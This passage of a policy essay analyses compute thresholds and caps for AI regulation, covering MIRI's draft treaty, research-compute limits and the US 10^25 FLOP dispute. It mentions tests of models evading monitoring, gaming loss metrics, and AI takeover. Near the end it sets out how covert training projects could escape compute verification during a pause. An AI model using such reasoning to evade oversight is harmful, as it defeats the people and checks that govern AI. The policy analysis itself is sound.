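A percentile threshold also requires a list of models to rank. If small models expand the list from 200 to 2,000, the top ten percent grows from 20 models to 200, and the threshold falls. A regulator would therefore have to decide which models count, and that choice could matter more than the percentage. A developer also couldn't be certain before training whether its model would make the top ten percent, unless the regulator used the previous year's figures. A threshold tied to the largest training run needs no list, but it depends on a number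 that companies tend to keep secret, and a single enormous run would raise the threshold enough to release many other models from oversight.

I think the more serious problem is that Hooker's proposal fits poorly with her own argument. She says that a given amount of compute yields more capability each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a threshold set at a percentile rises as long as training runs keep growing. A model with the abilities that worried regulators last year could then be exempt this year because other models had become larger. California's legislature raised a version of this concern in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which warn that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

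Heim and Koessler don't think it is obvious whether the compute threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. It should go up if experience shows that the models above it are harmless, or if so many small developers cross it that oversight becomes too costly. The right direction also depends on how many malicious actors there are and how well society can cope with attacks. A moving threshold based on rank identifies only who is ahead, so it is better suited to searching for new dangers than to controlling known ones.

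### Measuring something closer to capability

Effective compute tries to correct for efficiency by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Heim and Koessler think it is a better proxy than raw compute, but the multiplier is hard to measure. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han's small experiments imply, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years after the reference date has an effective compute of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, which would put the same model at 1.6 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the model only on the second estimate. Developers also differ in efficiency, and those who know their own multiplier have a reason to understate it.

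Capability tests directly check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit a software flaw. They come closest to what regulators want to know, and Heim and Koessler would use them to decide which restrictions apply, as would Transformer. But testers need a trained model and enough time and skill to draw out its abilities, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that they may still miss an ability nobody thought to look for. The Hugging Face break-in happened during this sort of test, so a law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities also has to require secure places to do it.

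Hooker's other proposal is an index that combines compute with other measures. An index is harder to dodge than a single number and can include factors that compute doesn't measure. But someone has to choose the weights, and two reasonable sets of weights can rank the same models differently. Some plausible ingredients, such as the number of users, are also unknown until after release. The EU already has a looser version of the idea in the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Because that power relies on officials' judgment instead of a formula, companies can't predict the result as easily.

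### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

The newest candidate is pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set level. This voluntary scheme for slowing development goes well beyond the reporting thresholds that Hooker criticized. But this measure addresses one of her main objections to compute, because loss falls when better data or a better architecture lets a developer do more with the same compute.

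Comparing models by loss requires a common test, which doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz points out that loss scores depend on the text a company tests on and on how its models divide text into tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic in December with three objections. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may also be capable.

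The other two objections concern how companies would respond to the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, explains that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, with almost no downside. This makes loss easier to game than compute, because using less compute usually makes a model less capable. Companies might also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic says that it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

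Kaplan would still have companies share their models' loss, along with a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures resemble Hooker's index, although they are meant to pace development, not to decide who files reports. Faisal notes that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies, because nobody else can run these measurements on unreleased models. A compute total is cruder than any of these measures, but a regulator can roughly check it with the company that supplied the chips.

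## Low and high limits when algorithms keep improving

Hooker thinks a law can easily set its compute threshold too low, so that it covers too many models, or too high, so that it has no practical effect. Her example of a threshold that is too low is the US executive order's 10^23 operations for biology models. xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute without any clear rise in risk.

The order only required reports. If 10^23 had been a cap, nobody could legally have trained the model. Hooker doesn't propose a cap at any level, but the problem she describes is more serious for a cap than for a reporting requirement.

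### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a government forbids training above C operations, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer who trains right up to the cap has an effective compute of:

C × g^t

To hold the best legal model at its original level of capability, the government would have to lower the cap to:

C ÷ g^t

For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, three years of progress gives:

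| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Effective compute under the fixed cap | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 60 | 2 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^19 |

Patel and Han's small experiments imply the lowest rate, and a common estimate from historical trends is threefold. The highest rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In December 2025, it published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match earlier models, might be 60-fold. At that rate, a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could reach the lowered cap in under a day and a half.

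Hooker's critique is a reason to distrust any single value of g, because efficiency grows at different rates for different tasks and scales, and sometimes jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An official who measured g from training alone would also set it too low, because that measure leaves out the gains from longer reasoning when the model is used.

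Errors in g also compound. If officials assume a threefold gain a year and the real gain is tenfold, the cap is 37 times too high after three years. If the real gain is 1.9-fold, the cap is about four times too low by then, and it bans models no more capable than those the law originally allowed.

A cap could slow g down. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and some methods only show a benefit in large training runs, which the cap would forbid. But a limit on the size of one run doesn't limit the number of runs. In a month, 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 10^26 operations. Under a cap of 10^24, a company that owned them could do a hundred training runs at the limit every month. This might even raise g at small scales, because the company couldn't use its chips for larger runs. To restrict the compute available for research, a government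 would have to limit the chips or the experiments as well.

### A low cap with a ban on research

Officials can allow for an uncertain g by setting the cap below the dangerous level. If the cap is a tenth of that level, a threefold yearly gain uses up the margin in about two years and a tenfold gain uses it up in one. Lowering the cap on a schedule makes the margin last longer, provided officials can estimate g and enforce the lower cap. They can also try to hold g near 1 by restricting research.

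Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, combine low limits with research restrictions in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same limits as the original text of November 2025:

- A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first see the code and have access to the data.
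- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
- All training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s must keep the chips in a monitored facility.

The definitions address some of Hooker's complaints about counting. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inspectors would count the raw number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't shrink the total by changing the number format.

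MIRI and Hooker agree that nobody can say how much compute a dangerous model would take. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust exact thresholds, while MIRI uses it to defend low ones, comparing the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where a driver should brake. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but warns that it may be too late by the time anyone can test a model. It also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. At a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, 10^24 operations would by then achieve what had previously taken 3 to 9 × 10^24.

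MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. An international technical body could revise the number, subject to a veto by either the United States or China, and in an emergency its head could change it immediately for thirty days. The body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether the limits still made sense. This is slower than Hooker's automatic adjustment, but it lets the body set the cap by what models can do instead of by the size of other people's models.

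The research restrictions are the most drastic part of the draft. They cover research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to ban. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

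Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they have few alternatives. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as quickly. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below one chip after three years. After four, it would be a fifth of a chip, which is about the power of a consumer PC by MIRI's comparison. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

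Policing ideas is also difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also allow only approved methods in monitored runs, so a new method would be a sign of illegal research. But a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing, as they acknowledge in the draft. Once someone finds a much more efficient method, it can spread far more easily than chips can, so a research ban might stop most of the work and still fail.

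The draft has another gap, related to Hooker's point about computation at the time of use: it lets people keep running existing models on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, but they warn that checking what a model is being used for is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Their judgment may not have held for long, since a year later researchers in the same field were proposing limits on which models companies may use for AI research.

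### The price of a low cap

A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization, and 10^22 takes about a month on ten. Each tenfold cut in the cap therefore means looking for clusters a tenth of the size, which could be in many more places. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

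Their limit of 16 chips is well inside the difficult range. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster that size. The limit is so low because 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, under fairly optimistic assumptions. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the treaty can make large illegal runs very slow but can't reliably stop small ones.

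A low cap also bans models that nobody considers especially dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, compared with about 30 above 10^25. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI doesn't think even the stronger frontier models of the time were dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. Meta's Llama-3 8B and xTrimoPGLM would be below the cap, but each would need foreign inspectors at the training site unless the technical body made an exception. If Hooker is right about xTrimoPGLM, this means an ordinary protein model would need international inspection.

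A commenter on MIRI's explanation considers it possible that 10^20 operations will turn out to be enough to train a superintelligence, in which case one H100 could do the training in 27 hours. No inspectorate could enforce a cap at that level, so the commenter thinks a plan should avoid depending on one. MIRI concedes that higher limits are easier to monitor, but it gave this little weight in choosing its numbers. That makes sense for a margin of safety, but a lower limit adds to the margin only if inspectors can detect violations of it.

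Better monitoring would help, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. For instance, chips with tamper-resistant counters that record their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Software can already recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperate. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when training is spread across several providers.

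### Limiting research compute instead of training runs

If the problem is that research keeps changing what a training run can do, a government could limit the compute used for research instead of the size of runs. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Each company would keep the share it uses to improve capabilities below a cap, for example 15%. That share would include experiments on algorithms and data as well as training stronger models.

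In their illustration, the change cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64% to about 19%, and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to about 51%. The limit acts on one of the drivers of g, so nobody has to forecast g or know what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

Capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research is still a rough limit, because total compute can grow. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute about fourfold, but if the company's total compute then doubles twice, its research compute is almost back where it started. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year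 to put a stronger regime in place, such as MIRI's treaty.

Hooker's complaint about poorly specified measures applies here too, since somebody has to decide which work improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they have no precise definition. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the plan's website, suggests that each disclosure describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, which would still be large for a cap of 15% if all of it went in one direction.

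Some of the same people had suggested other limits in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety work, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, which avoids the argument over what counts as safety, since few companies would give away a valuable advance. They also suggest that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Ideally, they would limit the risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors, but they acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and that a government could abuse them.

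### The American dispute over 10^25

In the United States, the main debate in 2026 was about a threshold for scrutiny, not a cap. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated models trained above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's existing policy proposals into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

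David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Small firms would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems, and large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily. Hashim (2026) criticized the bill from the opposite side in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that it was weaker than a rival bill and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

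Anthropic addressed the number on December 4, through McCandlish's disclosure. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold near Sacks's figure for the frontier would miss most of a leading company's models. Sacks's figure may fit the next generation better. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He expects the larger model that the company plans to start training in January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27.

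Sacks has a point about small firms. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about a million dollars, which suggests about ten million for 10^25, and many startups can raise that much. But Anthropic's proposal is meant for large developers, and a company-size test, like the revenue test in the state laws, can exempt startups without raising the compute threshold. The drawback is that a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model escapes the heaviest duties, which is the sort of case Hooker worries about.

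### Secret projects during a pause

Smaller frontier runs mean some missing reports under a reporting law, but under a treaty that pauses AI development, they could make a secret project easier to hide. The day after McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN wrote on the forum LessWrong that it was "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. backslashN's main example was Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, which would make advances in algorithms public. backslashN understood publishing them to be safe only as long as governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them.

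Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than the plan's authors assumed, so a pause can't last as long. The disclosure suggests that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that efficient algorithms are easier to find.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which may be much more than a typical commercial model needs. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

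Nesov's reply is reassuring only about the start of a pause. A secret project could take a year rather than a month, and in a year about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100s, but they aren't confident that anyone could find one with 300, which would be enough if algorithms improved threefold a year for three more years. Under Plan A, the people running the secret project could read about those improvements as they were published. MIRI's research ban is meant to keep the number of chips needed near 8,000, but if it works only partly, each leaked discovery shortens the pause.
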